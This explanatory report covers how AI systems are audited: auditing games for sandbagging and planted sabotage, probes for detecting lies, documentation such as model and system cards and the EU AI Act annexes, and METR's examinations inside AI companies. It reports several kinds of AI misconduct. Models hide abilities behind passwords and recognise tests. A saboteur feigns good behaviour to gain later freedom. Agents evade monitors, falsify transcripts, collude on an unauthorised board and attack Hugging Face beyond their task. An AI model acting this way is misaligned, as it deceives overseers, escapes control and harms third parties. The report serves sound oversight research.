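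White-box tools sometimes made a large difference. With chat alone, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders and in 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two of the black-box tools with helpers each led to 15 successful runs, so white-box access was useful for this model but not necessary.

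### Innocent models and false alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* had something to hide, and wrong guesses cost nothing. Real examiners also have to clear systems that are behaving properly.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two of them did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the team prove that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the examiners.

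The examiners spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes for deception. They classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. In a second round of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models and classified two correctly, the same score they would have had if they had flagged every model.

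The sandbaggers were hard to detect from their answers because they had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. Probes gave the right result on one of the sandbaggers, but the probes also reacted to the double negatives. Further training worked best. After training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question, both sandbaggers returned to full performance. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

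This may not matter much for some purposes. An examiner who wants to know how dangerous a model could become can train it briefly and measure the result, without working out whether it was sandbagging. The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers do not always have access to training, and that training may not work for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer.

Black-box testing did much better against models that did not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. An auditing agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who read the results identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and scores revealed only one saboteur. Individual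 transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent obscured it by averaging over thousands of conversations. The innocent versions also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages less informative. An outside examiner who receives only a summary or average scores could therefore miss misbehaviour that is clear in the transcripts.

### Exchange rates between access, data and computing

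Goyal and colleagues asked how much of one resource can make up for another. They varied three at once:

- Access is how far into the model the examiner can see.
- Data is the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute is the size of the examiner's probe, which here is a small neural network, measured in parameters.

They trained a probe for each of the 64 combinations on cases with known answers, then scored it on new cases. They then drew curves through the combinations that gave the same score. An examiner can make up for less of one resource with more of another where a curve slopes. Where a curve runs parallel to an axis, adding more of the resource on that axis does not change the score.

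| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the examiner | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Systems | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Yes/no prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | The same | Reply text; word probabilities; hidden layers at six depths |
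| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

**Fairness.** The fairness gap is the difference between the average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

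If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. For reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and seeing the hidden layers does not enlarge the sample of outputs. Suppose each group gets a "yes" half the time. The observed difference between the two groups' averages will typically be off by about 0.5 after two queries per group, and by about 0.1 after 50 queries per group.

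**Substituted answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to detect by choosing a similar query to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen dishonest response higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every dishonest response above every honest one gets 1.

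With only the yes/no predictions, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the input that later layers have lost. Together, these gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is still weak for a detector. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

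**Lies.** For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from a public collection called Liars' Bench. In these transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The probe gets the question, the reply and some of the model's activations, but not the instruction.

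Without hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC by about 0.17. The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer 0.01 or less. A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts averaged 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. The averages conceal large differences between the four models, which these results for the largest probes show:

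| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

Most of the advantage of access over data comes from Qwen. Access and data helped about equally on Gemma, and on Mistral the extra transcripts helped more than access to the hidden layer. A rule based on any one of these models would be wrong for another.

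Compute made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a linear probe, did about as well as the neural networks. Extracting the activations for all four models took only 2.4 hours of chip time, so the obstacle for an outside examiner is getting permission.

### Lies that the probe has not seen before

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model picks a wrong option on such a question. In the third, it describes itself as the opposite of what it normally claims to be.

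With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On wrong-option lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. For probes with hidden layers, more training data reduced performance on new lies by an average of 0.015 to 0.028, and more access reduced performance on wrong-option lies.

The probes probably learned to recognise something about the training situation, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, along with anything common to lies in general. Llama's results fit this explanation, because its smallest drop was on lies about itself, where the hidden instruction may also be to lie. A model that conceals something in a real audit may have no such instruction.

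Even a detector with a score of 0.99 would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. If the scores it gives to lies and to honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, it might catch 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then out of a million replies it would flag 950 lies and 49,950 honest replies, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

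### Applying the results to real audits

Goyal and colleagues trained the small classifiers, which take five numbers as input, on random synthetic data. These classifiers are useful because the researchers could make more than a thousand and knew the right answer for each. A real examiner usually has one system and no collection of similar systems with known faults for training a probe.

The fairness result probably carries over anyway, because estimating the average of any system's outputs requires a large enough sample. In a real audit, the examiner must also choose queries that represent the people the system will judge, a difficulty the experiment leaves out.

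The score of 0.50 for substituted answers should also hold more widely, because a plausible "yes" doesn't show which question produced it unless the examiner already has some idea of what the model would answer. The gains from access are less certain, because the developer in the experiment hands over genuine activations from the other input, and a more determined cheat could try to fabricate them. Goyal and colleagues expect that many layers would be harder to fake than one answer. Where practical, a cryptographic proof of inference addresses the problem more directly by tying the reply to the query.

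The transcripts used to study lying come from large language models, but they test one narrow situation. They also have to be labelled, so somebody must know which replies are lies before a probe can learn from them. Liars' Bench identifies the lies by asking the models the same questions under neutral conditions. An examiner could do that for facts about cities, but it would be much harder for a model's intentions.

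The three tasks partly settle a disagreement about whether an examiner can substitute one resource for another. Goyal and colleagues describe access, data and compute as "fungible", whereas Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. Both can be right, depending on the task. An examiner measuring a fairness gap can use more queries instead of access to the hidden layers, but no number of queries made up for missing access in the second task. The experiment also left out training data and internal documents, which may have decided the outcome of the 2025 auditing game. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify the full set of resources for each purpose, which is more useful than a general right to "white-box access".

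The planted behaviours in the auditing games have a similar weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually over a whole training run. However, a team trying to defeat the examiners made the sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues think these may be harder to detect than models that start sandbagging by accident. The detection rates of 58% and 35.5% are therefore useful for comparing tools, but they do not estimate how often a real audit would succeed.

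### Models that recognise tests

All behavioural evidence depends on the system acting the same way when nobody is testing it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reported more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

One exchange in the sabotage experiment shows how this could mislead an examiner. When an employee pressed one of the saboteurs to release a model without authorisation, it considered in its written reasoning whether the request was real or a test. It noted that if this was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and an examiner who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

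Test recognition weakens clean results much more than bad ones. If a model does something harmful in a test, the examiner has learned that it can. If it behaves well, it may be reliable or may have recognised the test. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, 3,000 clean tests count as only about 300, and the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The examiner usually doesn't know the real proportion, so can't correct for it. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. They suggest that full transcripts of the developer's internal tests could help distinguish good behaviour from test recognition.

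Examiners can also make their tests more realistic. Anthropic measured realism by having a language model judge which of two transcripts came from real use. In tests for cheating on coding tasks, the judge chose the test transcript 4.6% of the time when Anthropic's auditing agent invented the whole scenario, and 32.8% of the time when the agent used real system prompts, tools and codebases. If the two transcripts were indistinguishable, the figure would be about 50%. Very high-stakes or implausible scenarios were still recognizable as tests because of the task itself, even in more realistic surroundings.

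The developer owns the materials that made the tests more realistic, so an outside examiner with only API access would have to invent their own.

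## Technical manuals for AI systems and how complete they are

If a developer gives examiners no test materials or internal access, they can still use whatever it has published. An engine mechanic can rely on one manual for the parts, their limits and the overhaul steps. AI developers spread comparable information across several kinds of document, none of which specifies limits for a model's weights.

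### Model cards and datasheets

In 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. It would describe the dataset's purpose and contents, how the data was collected and labelled, and which uses would be unsuitable. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a similar document for trained models. It gives the model's intended uses, test conditions, test results and known limitations.

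An examiner can learn from these documents what the developer intended. But a model card usually covers only the model, not the filters, system prompt or tools that a product adds, and a test score is hard to check without the questions and settings behind it. Even the intended use, which is easy to state for most machines, is hard to state for a general chatbot. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

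Researchers usually study the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of them and found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards in 11 categories. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% listed uses outside the model's scope, and only about 20% covered interpretability. Some cards may omit interpretability simply because developers of large models often have little to report about it.

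Popular models are somewhat better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards of popular models and found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The 18 cards had a median length of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for the wider groups of popular models they came from, so the share with such sections is probably lower among popular models in general. A thorough card is also weak evidence of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected the cards of 500 models by hand and found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance.

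Few developers document their training data fully, even when they publish the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable releases with downloadable weights. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions, suppliers and licences. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a company can search its lists to see which of its products use that library. An AI bill of materials adds the training datasets, any older model that the developer adapted, and parts of the model card. An examiner can use it to find out where the parts came from, but not how they behave together. The list may also be wrong. Some research tools reduce that risk by producing the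 list during training and signing it, with hashes of the files involved.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of such a list a program could fill in from public information. They took 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and ran a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on every one. The generator also gives each list a score out of 100:

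score = P × Σ wᵢ (fields present in category i ÷ all fields in category i)

Here wᵢ is the number of points available for a category, and P is a penalty factor that falls below 1 when important fields are missing. The mean score was 54.31. The category averages show where it came from:

| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as format and serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
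| Metadata, such as purpose, supplier and standards followed | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic information, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card, such as datasets, limitations and safety risks | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and downloads | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

These averages add up to 57.0, and penalties lower the mean to 54. That mean is much less impressive than it looks, because nearly half of the points come from the first two categories, which hardly differ between models. The generator can fill in a format and serial number even for a model with no documentation, and the lowest score in the set was 46.6.

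In other places the generator probably missed information. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although *Learning From the Best* found such sections in popular cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's method of extracting text may affect which fields appear. It may also have affected their finding that only 211 lists, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description instead of a placeholder.

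Comparisons between groups of models are more reliable, because the same generator processed all of them. Technical limitations appeared in 49% of the lists where developers had linked a research paper and named a dataset, compared with 7% where they had done neither.

### System cards

A system card covers a product or model release more broadly, including tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards and sometimes the reasons for releasing it. System cards can be very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 recent cards, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. Even a card that long may leave out much of what an examiner needs.

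*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 each.

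Several of the indicators correspond to questions an examiner would ask about a developer's tests:

| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| List of risks considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
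| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

The last row affects the first because a model that saw the test questions in training may have memorised the answers, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well it handles new questions. The companies were even less open about how they built their models. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for matters such as training data, computing power and cost.

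The average score fell by about a third from 58 in the previous edition, from 2024, partly because the scoring changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, made some of the others stricter, added 55 new ones and scored a different set of companies. Some of the decline does reflect reduced transparency. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The scores also depend partly on companies' effort, since they rose by 9.71 points on average after companies saw their first results and responded.

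Many products have no card of their own because their makers build on someone else's model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 AI agents, products that can carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, of which eight concerned safety. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety fields:

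| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, an examiner would have at best a card for the underlying model, which cannot cover the planning software, tools and memory that another company added. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the index, but the researchers found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it.

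For some business products, no single company can write the whole manual. A company that uses HubSpot's Breeze, for example, sets up its own agents on HubSpot's platform, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and the customer that sets them up has no way to inspect the models.

Staufer and colleagues looked only at public material, so an empty field does not show that a developer did no testing. They sent their findings to all the companies and gave them four weeks to submit corrections, but received substantive comments on only four agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about what agents can do but little about safety.

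### Checking the claims about one product

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, is one of the better-documented products in the index. It browses websites and uses a terminal on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. A reader can use the system card alone to check which risks OpenAI tested for and whether its conclusions follow from the results it gives, but needs more than the card to check the results themselves. The table sorts OpenAI's main published claims about the product, along with three assumptions a reader must make to rely on them.

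| Claim or assumption | What a check would take | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs its requests to websites | Comparing a signature with OpenAI's published key | Any website owner |
| The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, such as paying | Trying many purchases | Any customer, though only for the cases tried |
| The terminal has limited access to the network | Reading the settings of the virtual computer | An examiner with access to the harness |
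| The model resists attempts to get around its rules at the stated rate | OpenAI's test prompts and the version it tested | An examiner with access |
| The model has the stated level of ability in biology and cyberattacks | A version without refusals or filters, and specialist knowledge | An examiner with deeper access |
| OpenAI reported all the important results, including bad ones | Complete internal records and interviews with staff | Nobody outside, so readers have to trust OpenAI |
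| The test questions were not in the training data | A search of the training data | Nobody outside, so readers have to trust OpenAI |
| Customers get the version that OpenAI tested | Server records, or attestation | Nobody outside, so readers have to trust OpenAI |

Even the first row has a limitation, because a valid signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but not that the agent signs every request it makes.

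Newer disclosures also differ in what an outsider would need to check them. An outsider would need Anthropic's logs to confirm the company's estimate of how much traffic Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected. Verifying OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests would require the test transcripts, preferably with the model's written reasoning. Readers have some reason to believe OpenAI's report even without that evidence, because the finding is unflattering.

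### Audit cards

When outside examiners do get access, readers need to know what kind, and for how long. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard way to report this, either in a separate document or as part of a system card. An audit card would cover six things:

- who the examiners are, including their expertise and background
- what they examined, for what purpose, and what would make the findings out of date
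- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and funding they had
- who selected and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can submit corrections

The researchers then looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. All 20 described the tests at least in outline, but only 7 specified the examiners' resources or access. Three covered conflicts of interest, contracts or how the organisation chose the examiners, and even those mostly concerned people hired to take the same tests as the model for comparison. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete.

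That last omission matters a great deal for AI products. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026, so results from a test finished the day before would no longer have described what most users got. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that findings should state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

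An audit card describes how a system was examined, and even a perfectly documented system could still be unsafe. Staufer and colleagues scored the 20 reports only on how thorough the reporting was, not on the quality of the testing. A report could get full marks for the item on outside review even if there had been none, as long as the examiners disclosed and justified this. Somebody would also have to check that the examiners' statements were true. The extra paperwork also takes time, which examiners often lack.

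### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act turns much of this documentation into a legal duty. Annex IV of the Act applies to high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or as safety components of products. Annex XI applies to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Annex IV* and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XI*, a law firm's copy of the text, set out the two lists. In outline, they require:

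| Subject | Annex IV: high-risk systems | Annex XI: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose, provider and version; instructions for use | Intended tasks; acceptable use policies; kinds of system the model can go into |
| Parts | Software and firmware versions, hardware, links to other systems, components from other companies | Architecture, number of parameters, formats of inputs and outputs, licence |
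| Design | General logic, main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises | The same for the model and its training |
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Type, origin, selection and amount; methods for detecting bias |
| Computing | Resources for development, training and testing | Computing power, training time and energy use |
| Tests | Methods, metrics, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | For models with "systemic risk", evaluation methods and results, and any adversarial testing |
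| Limits | Accuracy, including for particular groups; foreseeable unintended outcomes | For models with "systemic risk", how the developer identifies limitations |
| After release | Changes over the system's lifetime; plan for monitoring it in use | No separate entry, but the provider must keep the document up to date |

Annex IV also requires information on human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management, and the technical standards the provider applied, along with a copy of the provider's declaration that the system complies with the law. "Systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

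Annex IV is closer to an engine manual than any of the voluntary cards are, because it requires a list of parts and signed test reports. It differs from an engine manual in that the provider chooses most of the metrics and limits that an inspector would compare the system with. Both annexes also leave room for judgement, since Annex IV requires information "as applicable" to the system and Annex XI requires what is appropriate to the model's size and risk. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires a high-risk system to have its documentation before it goes on the market, though small companies may use a simplified form. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide of more than 50 pages to help companies write this documentation.

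The Act does not make these documents public. National authorities can request the Annex IV file. When the law requires an outside assessment, so can a notified body, which is an organisation authorised to assess products. Customers get the instructions for use. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, can request the Annex XI file, while companies that build on a model get a shorter set of information. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI combines both sets of information in one Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or those companies. Signatories agree to consider publishing some of this information but do not have to publish it. Free and open-source models need no Annex XI file unless they pose systemic risk.

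An independent researcher therefore cannot obtain either file by asking, and would need some other legal right to the data, model or code. Compliance with these rules could improve greatly without changing the public transparency scores.

### Secrecy and confidential disclosure

Developers have reasonable grounds for withholding some details. Publishing them can help competitors and attackers. Publishing test questions can also make a test unreliable, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data.

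Companies also withhold information because they fear lawsuits, though withholding it for this reason benefits the public less. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and they cite one that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. They also suggest that publishing risk tests could increase a company's liability if someone is later harmed.

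Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but argue that a company can show them to examiners without making them public. A few members of the examining team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that examine AI systems, so they have an interest in the proposal, but companies do already share secrets on such terms with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire. The two reviews of Toyota's code are another precedent.

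Experience with the transparency index also suggests that companies can sometimes publish more than they think they can. Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for it. IBM earned all 34 points for how it built its model, but this is limited evidence because IBM put the model's cost at about $10 million. A company that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by explaining how it built it.

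Confidential disclosure requires the public to trust the examiners instead of the developer, which is difficult if the examiners' report omits who paid them and what they could see. Confidentiality also may not ease the fear of lawsuits, since a court might order an examiner to hand over notes.

The case for secrecy is strong for the exact settings of a filter, fairly strong for a training method that cost millions to develop, and weak for the share of test questions that also appeared in the training data. That last figure would be of little use to a competitor and no use to an attacker, but no company in the index adequately disclosed it.

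## Independent examinations carried out inside AI companies

Some AI companies now let outside examiners see unpublished internal material. The best-documented examples all date from 2026 and involve METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and relies on donations.

### Testing a model shortly before release

Most outside examinations are shallower than this. A developer gives an outside group access to a nearly finished model through an API, and the group runs its own tests in the time left before release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the UK defence think tank RUSI, describes the main kinds of test. Testers measure dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and look for unwanted tendencies, such as deception. They also try to get past a model's safeguards, or measure how much the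 model helps people carry out harmful tasks.

Such tests reveal a lot about a model but little about how its developer uses it. AI companies use their most capable models as agents that write code, run experiments and test other models. An examiner with only an API cannot find out which internal systems these agents can reach, or whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add that a model built only for internal use may get no outside test, because such tests are usually prompted by a planned release.

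### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's first deeper examination covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR combined the answers with six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and reports of past misbehaviour, some of which the companies had shared privately. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means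 to keep a large one hidden from an active investigation, or to keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change within months as models improved.

In March, a METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, tested the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so a current model would find it much harder to disable or fool them.

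### The inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, answers seven agreed questions:

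1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement excluded several other questions that an outsider might consider more important, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

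The three examinations compare as follows:

| | Pilot with four companies | Placement at Anthropic | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Top internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information | Internal monitoring systems | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning; over 70,000 messages and files; talks with nine researchers |
| People | A METR team | One METR researcher | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation |
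| Time | Four-week assessment period | Three weeks | Six days on site, in three visits |
| Scope | Risk of rogue deployments | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Seven questions about events from June 26 to July 13 |
| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | The same policy | No fee, but about $400,000 in free API credits |
| Control of publication | Companies could redact their own non-public information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report | Public account with redactions | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the agreed description of scope and terms |
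| Main limits | Not designed to provide robust accountability | Covered only some systems; a person stood in for the AI model | Main model unavailable; some records missing; analysis mostly by AI agents |

The team could not query the main model involved in the attack, a research version that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. According to OpenAI, its own researchers could not use it either. So the team could not test whether the model would do the same thing again or go further under other conditions. The team could read what the agents had written to themselves at the time, and this helped it answer some questions that it could not have answered from a list of their actions. For example, the agents often noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

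### Why two days would have been too short

OpenAI originally invited the team for two days, and later visits changed the findings. During the first visit, the team received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the team later took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. The team traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

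For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search that the team could understand and check. Some were already in the first set. This time the team linked 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the data. METR inferred that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the share of messages that can't be linked to these agents could be as high as 4.7% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" but not much more.

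The team discovered only after it had the fuller data that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were all small and obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, its report would have left out the falsification, even though one of the seven questions was about concealment.

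The team also had to trust OpenAI on some points. It saw only one transcript from before July 6 and accepted OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident was missing from that period. NASA had relied on Toyota in a similar way.

### Using AI agents to examine AI agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The team gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the team then checked what it could by hand.

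The agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

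GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but said it might have missed one. An outside team could reduce this risk by using a different company's model, though the company being examined might not allow confidential transcripts to leave its systems.

The report is more reliable on what happened and when than on why agents joined the attack. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. When tested on about 139,000 known times, this method had a median error of 12 seconds, although a few estimates were off by hours. But the team did not have time to carefully check the AI-generated labels for agents' motives.

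METR thought the inquiry would have been completely infeasible without AI help in the time available. Future examiners will probably face the same choice, since companies are running more and more agents and each one leaves a long record.

### The case for working inside the company

Charnock and colleagues want such examinations to become routine. In what they call an embedded assessment, independent examiners get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually while working in its offices. They expect five benefits:

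- Examiners can see sensitive material under the company's own physical security.
- They can assess risks that depend on internal systems and habits.
- They can ask follow-up questions and pursue surprises.
- They can find weaknesses before these cause an incident.
- If an incident happens anyway, they already know the systems and have the necessary contracts.

The Anthropic placement supports several of these points. The METR researcher found a flaw that let some agents' traffic escape monitoring, and METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours. The OpenAI inquiry suggests that follow-up questions are valuable, since the team got the fuller data by asking for it. The fifth benefit is still a prediction, because OpenAI had no embedded team when the July incident began.

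With internal access, examiners can also check whether a company's figures are misleading. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic lacked monitoring, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Even a tiny share of traffic can include the most dangerous activity, and an outsider who had only the percentage could not have known that these tests lacked those monitors.

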